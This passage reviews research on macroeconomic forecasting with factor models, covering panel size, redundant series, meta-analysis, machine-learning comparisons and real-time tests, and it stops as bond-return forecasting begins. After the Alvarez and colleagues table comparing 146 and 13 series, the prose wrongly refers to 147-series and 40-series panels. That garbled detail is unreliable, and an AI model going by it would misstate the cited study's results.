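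With lagged inflation in the regression, a single factor was enough to beat all the rivals in 11 of the 12 combinations of index and horizon. Stock and Watson had found in earlier work that a factor built only from measures of real activity gave MSEs about 10% below the best in the table.

### The cost of a missing factor

Stock and Watson also ran the forecasts with the number of factors fixed in advance. With lags of the target included, the relative MSEs at 12 months were:

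| Number of factors | Industrial production | Personal income | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 (0.11) | 1.03 (0.08) | 0.98 (0.06) | 1.01 (0.09) |
| 2 | 0.63 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.53 (0.24) | 0.77 (0.13) |
| 3 | 0.56 (0.26) | 0.77 (0.15) | 0.52 (0.23) | 0.84 (0.14) |
| 4 | 0.54 (0.26) | 0.76 (0.15) | 0.51 (0.23) | 0.83 (0.15) |

The first PCA factor moves mainly with output and employment, and it added no useful information beyond what the autoregression already used. Almost all of the improvement in forecast accuracy came from adding the second factor, which moves with interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. The second factor explains 8.5% of the variation in the panel, against 13.7% for the first, but it predicts future activity far better. A forecaster who used only the first factor would have concluded that the method did not work.

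Noise in the estimated factors could not have hurt the forecasts nearly as much as leaving out the second factor. The first six factors leave 61.5% of the panel's variance unexplained, so the rough formula applied to FRED-MD above gives the second factor an error variance v of 0.615/(215 × 0.085), or 0.034. Including this factor lowered the relative MSE for industrial production by 0.43. In the one-factor formula, a noise-free estimate would have lowered it by 0.43 × 1.034, or 0.445, so the noise raised the relative MSE by about 0.015. If correlated idiosyncratic errors tripled v, the increase would be about 0.04, still less than a tenth of the increase from leaving the factor out.

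Choosing the number of factors was also a source of error. For employment, choosing it by the information criterion led to a relative MSE of 0.99, while using two factors throughout would have given 0.77. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that two was a good choice, so 0.77 overstates the accuracy that was achievable. Even so, the difference is much larger than any plausible effect of noise in the estimated factors.

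### 215 series against 149

Bai and Ng's formula implies that a larger panel should give better forecasts, and for the most part it did. With all the lags included, the relative MSE for industrial production at 12 months was 0.57 with the full panel and 0.67 with the 149 complete series. The figures were 0.77 and 0.82 for personal income, and 0.48 and 0.56 for sales. The smaller panel gave better forecasts for employment, at 0.88 against 0.91 for the full panel, and for consumer prices at 24 months, at 0.59 against 0.74.

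The direction of the difference fits the factor-error account, but the difference is too large. Going from 149 series to 215 reduces v by about 30%, from 0.049 to 0.034 for the second factor. By the same calculation as before, this should lower the relative MSE for industrial production by about 0.006, or by 0.016 if correlated errors triple both values of v. The actual difference was 0.10, or 0.04 in the version without lagged factors. The extra 66 series were not available in every month, so the expected gain should be even smaller than calculated.

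Something other than lower noise probably contributed. The extra series may have carried information about the economy that the 149 lacked, which would change what the factors represent as well as how precisely PCA estimates them. The information criterion may have led to different numbers of factors and lags in the two panels. The gap may also be due to chance, since each relative MSE has a standard error of around 0.25, although errors common to both forecasts would make the standard error of the difference smaller. Stock and Watson also enlarged the panel by adding last month's value of each of the 149 series as a further column, but this brought no consistent improvement.

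All these results are based on revised data. Stock and Watson took every series from a database released in May 1999, and they warned that real-time data would have given different results. The autoregression used revised data too, so real-time data could have raised or lowered the relative MSE.

### Forty-six studies

By 2006 many researchers had repeated the exercise for other countries and periods, and some had found little or no gain. Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006), in *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, pooled the results of 46 studies in a meta-analysis. Each observation was a factor model's root mean squared error divided by a rival model's, for one target, horizon and specification. They collected 45,111 of these ratios and dropped the most extreme, which left 38,729.

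The average ratio was 0.981, which corresponds to a reduction in MSE of about 4%. By comparison, Stock and Watson's 0.57 for industrial production is a ratio of 0.75 on this scale. The average depended a good deal on the rival:

| Rival | Output | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.879 | 0.916 |
| Autoregression and similar models | 0.967 | 1.026 |
| VAR | 0.945 | 0.989 |
| Regression on a few indicators | 0.939 | 0.938 |
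| Other methods for large data sets | 1.010 | 1.069 |
| All rivals | 0.988 | 0.975 |

Factor models were somewhat more accurate than most small models, but for inflation they were less accurate on average than simple autoregressions. They also did slightly worse than other methods that can use many series, such as averaging the forecasts of many small models. Individual ratios varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

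To find out what made factor models do well, Eickmeier and Ziegler regressed the ratios on features of each study. A negative coefficient means that the feature went with factor models doing better against their rivals. The t-statistics in parentheses allow for correlation between results from the same study, and absolute values above about 2 are conventionally significant.

| Feature | Output | Inflation |
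|---|---|---|
| Number of series (logarithm) | −0.01 (−1.30) | −0.01 (−2.43) |
| Rolling window instead of recursive | −0.10 (−2.81) | −0.16 (−2.25) |
| Forni and colleagues' factor estimates instead of ordinary PCA | −0.08 (−5.67) | −0.12 (−2.08) |
| Kapetanios and Marcellino's factor estimates instead of ordinary PCA | −0.18 (−3.28) | −0.03 (−0.48) |

A coefficient of −0.01 on the logarithm of the number of series means that doubling the panel lowers the ratio by about 0.007, or a little over 1% in MSE. This is about what the factor-error formulas imply for panels of about 100 series, and much less than the difference between Stock and Watson's two panels. For output, the effect is not clearly distinguishable from zero. Selecting series before estimating the factors did not help on average, although Boivin and Ng's work on smaller panels had suggested that it could.

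The coefficient on rolling windows is far larger. Rolling windows should help if the factors or their loadings have changed. But the dependent variable is a ratio, so a negative coefficient could also arise if short windows harmed the rival models more than they harmed the factor models. The regression cannot separate these explanations.

The results on estimation technique bear most directly on whether better factors lead to better forecasts. The method of Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Lucrezia Reichlin gives more weight to series with a high signal-to-noise ratio and uses the leads and lags between series. George Kapetanios and Massimiliano Marcellino's method builds the factors from past data with a state-space model, which describes how unobserved variables evolve over time. Both can in principle reduce factor error, and both were associated with lower ratios than ordinary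 PCA. However, only one of the 46 studies applied the Kapetanios–Marcellino method to output, so the −0.18 comes from one author's study of Germany.

There are other reasons for caution. One study supplied more than 8,800 results, about half of those in the output regression, and 13 studies used Stock and Watson's US data set or a slightly modified version of it. When Eickmeier and Ziegler gave each study equal weight, the main coefficients changed little. But the features they recorded explain only 13% of the variation in the ratios for output and 17% for inflation. As Clements (2014) noted, the analysis draws on forecasting exercises that used fully revised data, and pooling them could not correct for that shared weakness.

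In the pooled results for output, the advantage of factor models shrank as the forecast horizon lengthened, whereas in Stock and Watson's 2002 experiment it tended to grow. For inflation, the horizon made no significant difference.

### Estimating the factors or specifying the regression?

Forni and colleagues estimate the factors differently from Stock and Watson. They also forecast differently, using the structure of the factor model to predict the target's common component instead of running an unrestricted regression. Comparing the two complete methods therefore cannot show which difference matters.

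Boivin and Ng (2005), in *Understanding and Comparing Factor-Based Forecasts*, examined the two steps separately, using five methods. When they simulated simple data with dynamics known to the forecaster, no method was consistently better or worse. When the dynamics were unknown and the errors had the complications of real data, Stock and Watson's approach had smaller forecast errors. It forecasts the target directly, without splitting it into common and idiosyncratic parts or specifying how the factors evolve. Boivin and Ng attribute its success to having fewer constraints and auxiliary parameters that could be wrong.

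Eickmeier and Ziegler found no such advantage for the unrestricted regression in their pooled results. D'Agostino and Giannone, in *Comparing Alternative Predictors Based on Large-Panel Factor Models*, also compared the two approaches step by step on a large US panel. The two were similarly accurate, and their forecasts moved very closely together. If two estimates of the factors lead to nearly the same forecast, replacing one with the other can't improve it much. For US data, this direct comparison is better evidence than the meta-analysis, because the studies there that used Forni and colleagues' method also differ from the rest in country, period and target.

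### Factor models beside machine learning

More recent studies compare factor models with a wider range of methods. Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, compared five classes of model and found that models using many series, along with combinations of forecasts, were best for real variables. For changes in inflation, a simple model with one lag of the variable and one lag of its error did best. Eickmeier and Ziegler had found the same division between activity and prices when comparing factor models with an autoregression.

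Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, ran 46 models on the 134 series of FRED-MD. They forecast five variables at horizons of 1 to 24 months, for the period 1980–2017. Their linear factor model is essentially Stock and Watson's, with lags. Among the alternatives was a kernel regression, which can follow curved relationships because it bases each forecast mainly on past months whose data resemble today's. Squaring their ratios of root MSEs gives the following relative MSEs against an autoregression:

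| Target and model | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production: linear factor model | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| The same, recessions only | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Industrial production: kernel regression on own lags | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Industrial production: lowest of all 46 models | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
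| Unemployment: linear factor model | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| The same, recessions only | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Unemployment: kernel regression on own lags | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

At 12 months, the factor model no longer beat the autoregression for industrial production. Its error relative to the autoregression's was 1.01, compared with 0.57 in Stock and Watson's results for 1970–1998. The factor model was still much more accurate in recessions, with a relative error of 0.69. Since the two models were about equally accurate over all months, the factor model must have been less accurate outside recessions. This suggests that part of the 2002 result came from the deep recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, although the two studies also use different panels and choose lags differently.

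The linear factor model did better for unemployment, matching or beating the kernel regression at 1 and 3 months. It fell behind at longer horizons, even though the kernel regression used only unemployment's own past. The row with the lowest figure of all 46 models somewhat overstates machine learning's accuracy, because nobody could have known in advance which model would do best at each horizon.

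For the other three variables, the best models were mostly nonlinear. The best models for housing starts and the spread between long and short interest rates generally used the large panel. For inflation at 3, 9 and 12 months, the best model was again a kernel regression without factors. At 24 months, a nonlinear model with factors cut the root MSE by more than 20%.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues then compared models that differ in only one respect to estimate what each component contributes. Nonlinear methods raised the out-of-sample R² in most cases, by up to 23 percentage points. Replacing PCA with penalised regression, which shrinks the coefficients on the original series or sets many of them to zero, brought no improvement on average and sometimes lowered the R² by up to 20 points. They recommend condensing the panel with PCA and then using the factors in a nonlinear method. On this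 evidence, the linear regression was a weaker part of the two-step method than the factors were.

The part of each series that the factors leave out can also contain useful information. *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* (2025) uses 122 FRED-MD series to forecast industrial production one month ahead from 2000 to 2019. It reports a lower MSE from adding a VAR for these idiosyncratic parts, with links between series based on a network. A VAR that used a penalty to set most links to zero brought no gain over the factor model alone.

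### A test with real-time data

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, avoided the problem of revised data by giving every model the FRED-MD vintage available at the time, for each month from August 1999 to December 2024. They scored the forecasts against figures published about six months after the target date, and left out targets in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic produced extreme values. The factor model is an autoregression with up to eight principal components added.

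The newest alternatives to factor models are time series foundation models, neural networks trained on very large collections of series so that they can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. The training data of general-purpose versions such as Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small may include some of the outcomes they are used to forecast. Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to rule this out. They trained it on artificial series, then adjusted it each month using series simulated from standard economic models fitted to that month's data vintage. Factor models generated 300 of the 2,100 simulated panels.

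The relative MSEs below, again squared from the published ratios, use an autoregression with one lag as the benchmark:

| Target and model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 123 series: factor model | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Median of 123 series: MACROCAST | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Employment: factor model | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Employment: MACROCAST | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
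| Industrial production: factor model | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Industrial production: MACROCAST | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment: factor model | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment: MACROCAST | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Federal funds rate: factor model | 2.48 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Federal funds rate: MACROCAST | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The factor model ranked third of five at one month by the median over all series, behind MACROCAST and Chronos-2. From three months on it ranked fourth, ahead only of a large VAR with shrunken coefficients. It did better on some of the main indicators. For industrial production, it was a close second to the VAR at one month. For unemployment, it beat MACROCAST at one and three months, though Chronos-2 and the VAR were well ahead of both at one month. It beat the benchmark by a statistically significant margin for employment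 and unemployment at one month. It trailed MACROCAST most on the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the US central bank targets, where its MSE one month ahead was about two and a half times the benchmark's.

The 12-month column is not comparable with Stock and Watson's because they forecast growth over the whole coming year, while Carriero and colleagues forecast the change in a single month a year ahead. Much of the change in a single month is unpredictable noise, so relative MSEs near 1 are unsurprising at that horizon. Horizons of one to six months are short enough for the factors to help, and for employment they still reduced the MSE to 13–24% below the benchmark's.

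## Boivin and Ng's comparison of 40 series with 147

Doubling the number of series halves the factor-error variance v only if the new series are as good as the old ones and have unrelated errors. In real panels, however, most added series are finer breakdowns of existing ones. These breakdowns are noisier and share errors with one another. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, found that adding such series can make forecasts worse.

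### An example with redundant series

Suppose that every series has a loading of one and an idiosyncratic error with a variance of one, and that the forecaster estimates the factor by a plain average. With ten series whose errors are independent, v is 1/10 = 0.10. Now add 30 series that all share one identical error, u. The error in the average becomes (e_1 + ... + e_10 + 30u)/40, and its variance is

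(10 + 30²)/40² = 910/1600 = 0.57

Quadrupling the panel raises v almost sixfold because the 30 new series get three-quarters of the weight but hold only one series' worth of information. Optimal weights would treat them as a single series, giving each one-thirtieth of the weight of an independent series. The panel would then provide eleven independent readings of the factor, and v would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

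PCA does worse than the plain average here. It weights the series to maximize the variance of their combination, and the shared error adds variance, so each of the 30 gets nearly twice the weight of each of the original ten. The last column uses the earlier one-factor example, in which the highest attainable R² is 50%.

| Panel and weights | v | R² of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent series, equal weights | 0.10 | 45.5% |
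| All 40 series, equal weights | 0.57 | 31.9% |
| All 40 series, first principal component | 0.72 | 29.1% |
| All 40 series, optimal weights | 0.09 | 45.8% |

Far fewer than 30 copies can do harm. With equal weights, the first added series lowers v to 0.091, a second with the same error raises it to 0.097, and a third raises it to 0.112, so adding all three is worse than adding none.

Instead of reweighting, a forecaster can extract a second component, because the shared error behaves like a second factor. The average of the ten and the average of the 30 can each be recovered from the two components. Given enough months, a regression on both components therefore gives the right weights and brings v back to 0.09, but it has one more coefficient to estimate.

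Boivin and Ng give a milder case, in which a researcher enters every series twice by mistake and v does not change. Adding series with independent errors can also reduce accuracy if the errors are large enough. For example, adding ten series to the original ten makes a plain average less accurate if the new errors have a variance above 3.

Redundancy of this kind is common in US data. In Boivin and Ng's panel of 147 series, 115 have an idiosyncratic error whose correlation with the error of at least one other series exceeds 0.5. The correlation between the errors of the Standard & Poor's composite and industrial stock indexes is 0.99.

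### Clean, noisy and correlated series

Boivin and Ng simulated panels to see how much this matters when PCA has to estimate everything. Each panel had 20 to 60 clean series with independent errors of moderate size, up to 15 noisy series with larger independent errors, and 1 to 60 series whose errors were partly copied from those of clean series. One to three factors drove the data. They simulated each of 12,150 combinations of settings 1,000 times, then regressed the results on the settings.

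Boivin and Ng scored the factors and the forecasts separately. Factor accuracy is the share of the true factors' variance that the estimated factors reproduce. Forecast closeness is the measure from Stock and Watson's simulations, which equals 1 when a forecast is identical to the one made with known factors. The table gives the initial effect of each change, in percentage points. Each additional series of the same kind has a smaller effect.

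| Change | Factor accuracy | Forecast closeness |
|---|---|---|
| One more clean series | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| One more noisy series | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| One more correlated series | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| One factor too few | −21.9 | −2.2 |
| One factor too many | +14.4 | +6.9 |

Correlated series made both the factors and the forecasts worse. The figure for noisy series is flattering, because the regression holds constant the average share of variance that the factors explain, and in practice noisy series lower that share. Even so, the benefit of another noisy series runs out at about 11 of them. (The threshold of 22 in the paper is the point at which their combined contribution is back to zero.)

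The last two rows show that the two scores can be only weakly related. Leaving out a factor lowered factor accuracy by 22 points but forecast closeness by only 2. Extracting one factor too many improved both, probably because, as in the 40-series example, a spare component can absorb errors that several series share.

### Which factor comes first

A second simulation removed correlated errors. It had two factors and two equally predictable targets, A, which depended on factor 1, and B, which depended on factor 2. Twenty series responded only to factor 1, with a loading of 0.8, and another 20 only to factor 2, with a loading of 0.6. A further 20 responded weakly, mainly to factor 1, and 40 responded weakly, mainly to factor 2. The last 40 were pure noise. In the table, the forecast gap is the squared distance between the forecast and the conditional mean, relative to the size of the conditional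 mean. A gap of zero means that the forecast matches the conditional mean exactly, and a gap near 1 means that it is useless.

| Series in the panel | Components used | Factor accuracy | Forecast gap, A | Forecast gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on factor 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| 20 on factor 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Both groups (40) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.07 |
| Both groups (40) | 2 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
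| Both groups and 60 weak series (100) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Both groups and 60 weak series (100) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| The same and 40 noise series (140) | 2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

With one component, adding the 60 weak series left factor accuracy at 0.50 but nearly tripled the forecast gap for target A. Most of the weak series responded to factor 2, so the first component tracked factor 1 less closely. Boivin and Ng call this oversampling, meaning that the panel contains more information about some factors than others. The best-covered factors may not be the ones that predict the target, so a forecaster may need more components than there are factors in the target's equation.

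With two components the problem disappeared. 40 informative series did nearly as well as 100, and Boivin and Ng stress how little accuracy improves beyond 40. But the weak series reduced the forecast gap for target B by about a sixth, because B's factor was the less accurately measured of the two. The 40 pure-noise series did almost no damage, which suggests that irrelevant data are less harmful than repeated data.

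### Forecasts from 33, 71 and 147 series

In their empirical test, Boivin and Ng forecast Stock and Watson's eight target series 12 months ahead for 1971–1997. The full panel contained the 147 monthly series available throughout 1959–1998. They re-estimated the factors each month, used an information criterion to select up to six of them (usually two), and added four lags of the target. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags.

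Ideally they would have used the optimal weights, but these require inverting the covariance matrix of the idiosyncratic errors. The estimated matrix has no inverse, because extracting k factors from N series leaves residuals with only N − k independent dimensions. They tried cruder rules instead, most of which start by estimating a six-factor model and examining its residuals:

- Drop every series whose residual is the one most correlated with some other series' residual, keeping the better-explained series when two are each other's closest match. This leaves 71 series.
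- Also drop the second most correlated ones, which leaves 33.
- Keep all 147, but weight each by the inverse of its residual variance.
- Keep all 147, but weight each by the inverse of its average absolute covariance with all the residuals, its own included. In the 40-series example, this rule would give exactly the optimal weights if the true covariances were known.
- Ignore the residuals and sort the series into 60 real, 46 nominal (prices, money, interest rates and exchange rates) and 41 volatile ones such as housing starts, orders and stock prices, then extract factors from each group.

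None of these rules depends on how well a series predicts the target. The table gives errors relative to the autoregression, with averages over the four activity variables and the four price indexes.

| Panel | Industrial production | Personal income | Sales | Employment | Average, activity | Average, prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 147, unweighted | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
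| 71 series | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 33 series | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 33 series, chosen from past data only | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| All 147, weighted by variance | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| All 147, weighted by covariance | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 46 nominal series | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
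| One factor from each group | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The 33-series panel matched or beat the full panel for activity and nearly matched it for prices, with less than a quarter of the data. But Boivin and Ng chose those 33 series using correlations from the whole sample, which no forecaster in 1971 could have known. When they chose from past data only, the average for activity was 0.75, against 0.76 for the full panel, and the price forecasts were somewhat worse. The choice was also sensitive to the number of factors in the initial model. Starting with three factors instead of six raised the 33-series average for activity from 0.72 to 0.94, while the average for the version based on past data stayed at 0.75. In the working-paper version, Boivin and Ng (2003) conceded that every rule for selecting the data is to some extent ad hoc.

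The results suggest that a forecaster could have dropped three-quarters of the series with little loss of accuracy, but not that dropping them reliably improved forecasts. Weighting the series has a better record than dropping them. When Boivin and Ng repeated the exercise, forecasting each of the 147 series, covariance-weighted factors beat unweighted factors for about 65% of them.

The 46 nominal series gave the best forecasts of activity, while factors from the 60 real series did no better than the autoregression. This fits the oversampling simulation. As in Stock and Watson's results, the full panel's first factor adds little to the target's own lags, and the useful information is in a later factor, which the nominal series measure directly. Noise in the estimated factors can't explain gains of this size, since in the earlier calculation for Stock and Watson's panel it added only about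 0.015 to the relative MSE. The smaller panels and the weights must have improved the forecasts mainly by changing which factors PCA found first.

### Ten series against a hundred

Alvarez, Camacho and Pérez-Quirós (2012), in *Finite sample performance of small versus large scale dynamic factor models*, compared forecasting from a few well-chosen series with forecasting from all available series. In both of their models, the factor depends on its own past values and is estimated with a Kalman filter.

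Their simulated economy has one factor and ten categories of data, such as output or prices. Each category has its own error, with a variance of about one. The large panel has ten series per category, and each series has an additional error. The small panel has one series per category and comes in two versions. One version uses "clean" series, which have only the category's error. The other uses "representative" series, chosen from the large panel because they correlate most with the rest of their category.

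With independent category errors, simple averaging would give v = 0.10 for the ten clean series, 0.20 for the ten representative ones and 0.11 for all hundred. However many series the large panel contains, it cannot get below 0.10, because ten category errors remain. The simulations, with 50 periods, came close to these values in the simplest case:

| Setting | Factor error: clean | Representative | All 100 | Forecast MSE: clean | Representative | All 100 |
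|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor barely persistent | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Same, series errors correlated within categories | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Same, and one category with 20 series | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Factor persistent | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| Same, series errors correlated within categories | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.39 |

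The clean series give better forecasts than the large panel in every row, but the design guarantees them an advantage because the large panel doesn't contain them. The representative series are the fairer test. Their forecasts are worse than the large panel's in the first row and better when one category is over-represented or the factor is persistent. Much of the effect of persistence is due to the short sample. With 150 periods, a persistent factor and no correlation within categories, the forecast MSE was 1.10 for the representative series and 1.09 for the large panel.

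Small differences in the forecast columns mean little because each figure is an average of only 1,000 squared errors. For example, the representative series have forecast MSEs of 1.22 and 1.35 in two rows where their factor error is the same.

Alvarez and colleagues also used a criterion to select the number of factors in the large panel, and found that more accurate factors did not always improve the forecasts. In the third row, where one category is over-represented, the criterion selected about two factors. Factor error fell from 0.32 to 0.20 and the forecast MSE from 1.56 to 1.34, much as in the 40-series example. In the second row, the criterion counted every category as a factor and selected about eleven. Factor error fell from 0.19 to 0.14, but the forecast MSE rose from 1.34 to 1.52 because the regression now had to estimate eleven factor coefficients from 50 periods.

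They then forecast US data for 1971–1998, using 13 representative series, one per category, against 146. These are the published ratios of root mean squared errors to those of an autoregression, with the number of factors chosen from the data:

| Target | Panel | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 146 series | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| | 13 series | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
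| Employment | 146 series | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| | 13 series | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Consumer prices | 146 series | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| | 13 series | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Producer prices | 146 series | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | 13 series | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two panels forecast activity about equally well, though the 147-series panel does better for employment at one month and industrial production at six. The 40-series panel is slightly better for prices throughout. Using a single factor works better still for consumer prices at six and twelve months, with values of about 0.80 and 0.75 for either panel.

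In *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, Caggiano, Kapetanios and Labhard (2009) studied the euro area, its six largest economies and the UK. According to Alvarez and colleagues, factors from pre-screened series often did as well as or better than those from larger sets, and the preferred set sometimes held only a fifth of the original series.

### Observed series in place of factors

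Armah and Swanson (2008), in *Seeing Inside the Black Box*, went further and replaced the estimated factors with one or more observed series. They started from Bai and Ng's variance formula, whose third term, the direct effect of factor error, would vanish if the factors were observed. A series that tracks the factors closely might therefore forecast better than the estimated factors, although the forecaster may pick the wrong series.

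To find such series, they regressed each candidate on the estimated factors and tested, month by month, whether the gap between the series and its fitted value was larger than factor error could explain. An exact proxy should fail a 5% test in about 5% of months, so they ranked the candidates by how close their failure rates were to 5%. In the "smoothed" version, they repeated the selection over an earlier period and kept the series chosen most often. The panel had 132 US series. The most frequent choices were two Standard & Poor's stock indexes, the dividend yield, the one-year Treasury rate and housing starts.

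The argument has a gap because the formula omits the proxy's own idiosyncratic error, which replaces the factor error unless the proxy is an exact combination of the factors. In Boivin and Ng's panel, six factors explain only 64% of the variance of the Standard & Poor's composite index. An average over a hundred series should measure the factors far better than this index does.

Armah and Swanson forecast seven variables for 1989–2003. Dividing their MSEs by that of the factor model, which used all the estimated factors and one lag of the target, gives:

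| Target and model | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices: one proxy, one lag | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Consumer prices: one proxy, chosen lags | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices: chosen lags only | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Industrial production: one proxy, one lag | 1.22 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production: one proxy, chosen lags | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
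| Industrial production: chosen lags only | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

They concluded that smoothed proxies often beat the factor model, except for prices at 24 months, where the factors were clearly more accurate. For consumer prices, the proxy beat the factor model only when its regression could also use more lags. With one lag each, the proxy was less accurate at every horizon. For industrial production at 12 months, the autoregression without any proxy also beat the factor model, so much of the proxy's gain probably came from dropping many factor coefficients. From the full 1960–2003 data, they estimated that the panel has 13 factors. The proxies did best in simulations where the target depended directly on series that matched the factors exactly. In those simulations, with 132 series, they beat the factors one month ahead in almost 90% of samples, though the average MSE was only 2–3%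 lower.

### Where larger panels still won

These studies found that a few dozen series, or even 13, can forecast about as well as the whole panel if they cover the main categories. They differ on whether smaller panels are better. Stock and Watson's forecasts were mostly more accurate with 215 series than with 149, and Eickmeier and Ziegler's pooled results slightly favoured larger panels and showed no average benefit from selecting series first.

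The results conflict partly because the extra series contain different information. In the simulation with two groups, adding weak series improved forecasts of the target whose factor the panel measured less well, while in the 40-series example the added series only repeated one error. Stock and Watson's 66 extra series may have been more like the weak series in the simulation. The number of factors allowed also affects the comparison. If a study fixes it at one, large panels will appear harmful whenever they are unbalanced, because the first component drifts towards the largest category. Allowing a second component removes much of that harm and therefore much of the small panel's advantage.

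## Ludvigson and Ng's bond-return forecasts and the re-examinations

Bond returns differ from output or prices as a forecasting target because investors who could forecast them would trade on the forecast, so any predictability that survives should be a reward for bearing risk. In 2009 Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng found that factors from a large macroeconomic panel predicted returns on US government bonds a year ahead, and that current interest rates did not contain this information. Other economists have since questioned their standard errors, their use of revised data and the value of such forecasts to an investor.

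### What a bond excess return is

A zero-coupon bond pays one dollar at maturity and nothing before. Write p⁽ⁿ⁾_t for the logarithm of its price in month t when it has n years left, and y⁽ⁿ⁾_t = −p⁽ⁿ⁾_t/n for its annual yield. An investor who buys the bond and sells it a year later, when it has n − 1 years left, earns an excess return of

rx⁽ⁿ⁾_(t+12) = p⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾_(t+12) − p⁽ⁿ⁾_t − y⁽¹⁾_t

The first two terms are the return on the bond. The last is the one-year yield, which the investor could have had without risk.

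Suppose the five-year yield is 5% and the one-year yield is 4%. The log price of the five-year bond is −5 × 0.05 = −0.25, which is a price of about 78 cents per dollar of face value. A year later it is a four-year bond. If the four-year yield is then 4.5%, the log price is −0.18, the return is 7% and the excess return over the one-year yield is 3%. If the four-year yield is 6%, the log price is −0.24, the return is 1% and the excess return is −3%.

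The same definition can be rearranged as

rx⁽ⁿ⁾_(t+12) = (y⁽ⁿ⁾_t − y⁽¹⁾_t) − (n − 1)(y⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾_(t+12) − y⁽ⁿ⁾_t)

The investor knows the first bracketed term at the time of purchase, so forecasting the return amounts to forecasting the change in the yield. For a five-year bond, a change of one percentage point in the yield moves the return by four percentage points.

Under the expectations hypothesis, the expected excess return is constant, so the historical average is the best forecast and the usual benchmark for bond returns. Whether the hypothesis holds matters to central banks as well as investors. A long-term yield is the average of expected short-term rates plus a risk premium. If long-term yields fall, a central bank needs to know whether investors expect a weaker economy or demand less compensation for risk, and a forecast of excess returns gives an estimate of the risk premium.

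### Forward rates and the spanning hypothesis

A forward rate is the interest rate an investor can lock in today for a loan that starts later. If the one-year yield is 4% and the two-year yield is 4.5%, the forward rate for the second year is 2 × 4.5 − 4 = 5%. John Cochrane and Monika Piazzesi regressed the average excess return on two- to five-year bonds on the one-year yield and four forward rates, and used the fitted value as a single predictor. This forward-rate factor explained 30–35% of the variation in the next year's returns within their sample and made other yield-based predictors redundant.

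In the standard models of interest rates, yields are linear functions of a few underlying variables. A researcher can work backwards from the yields to those variables, so the yield curve already contains any macroeconomic news that matters for future returns, and adding other data should not improve forecasts. Economists call this the spanning hypothesis. It can fail even if investors know everything in the macroeconomic data. Gregory Duffee showed that if slow growth raises the risk premium and lowers expected short-term rates by the same amount, the two effects cancel and the yield hardly moves.

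### Factors from 132 series

Ludvigson and Ng, in *Macro Factors in Bond Risk Premia* (2009), tested the spanning hypothesis with 132 monthly series for 1964–2003, a panel similar to Stock and Watson's. An information criterion indicated eight factors, which together explain half of the panel's variance. To select among them, they first ran a separate regression of returns on each factor. They kept the factors that improved the BIC, then checked whether squares or cubes of those factors improved it further.

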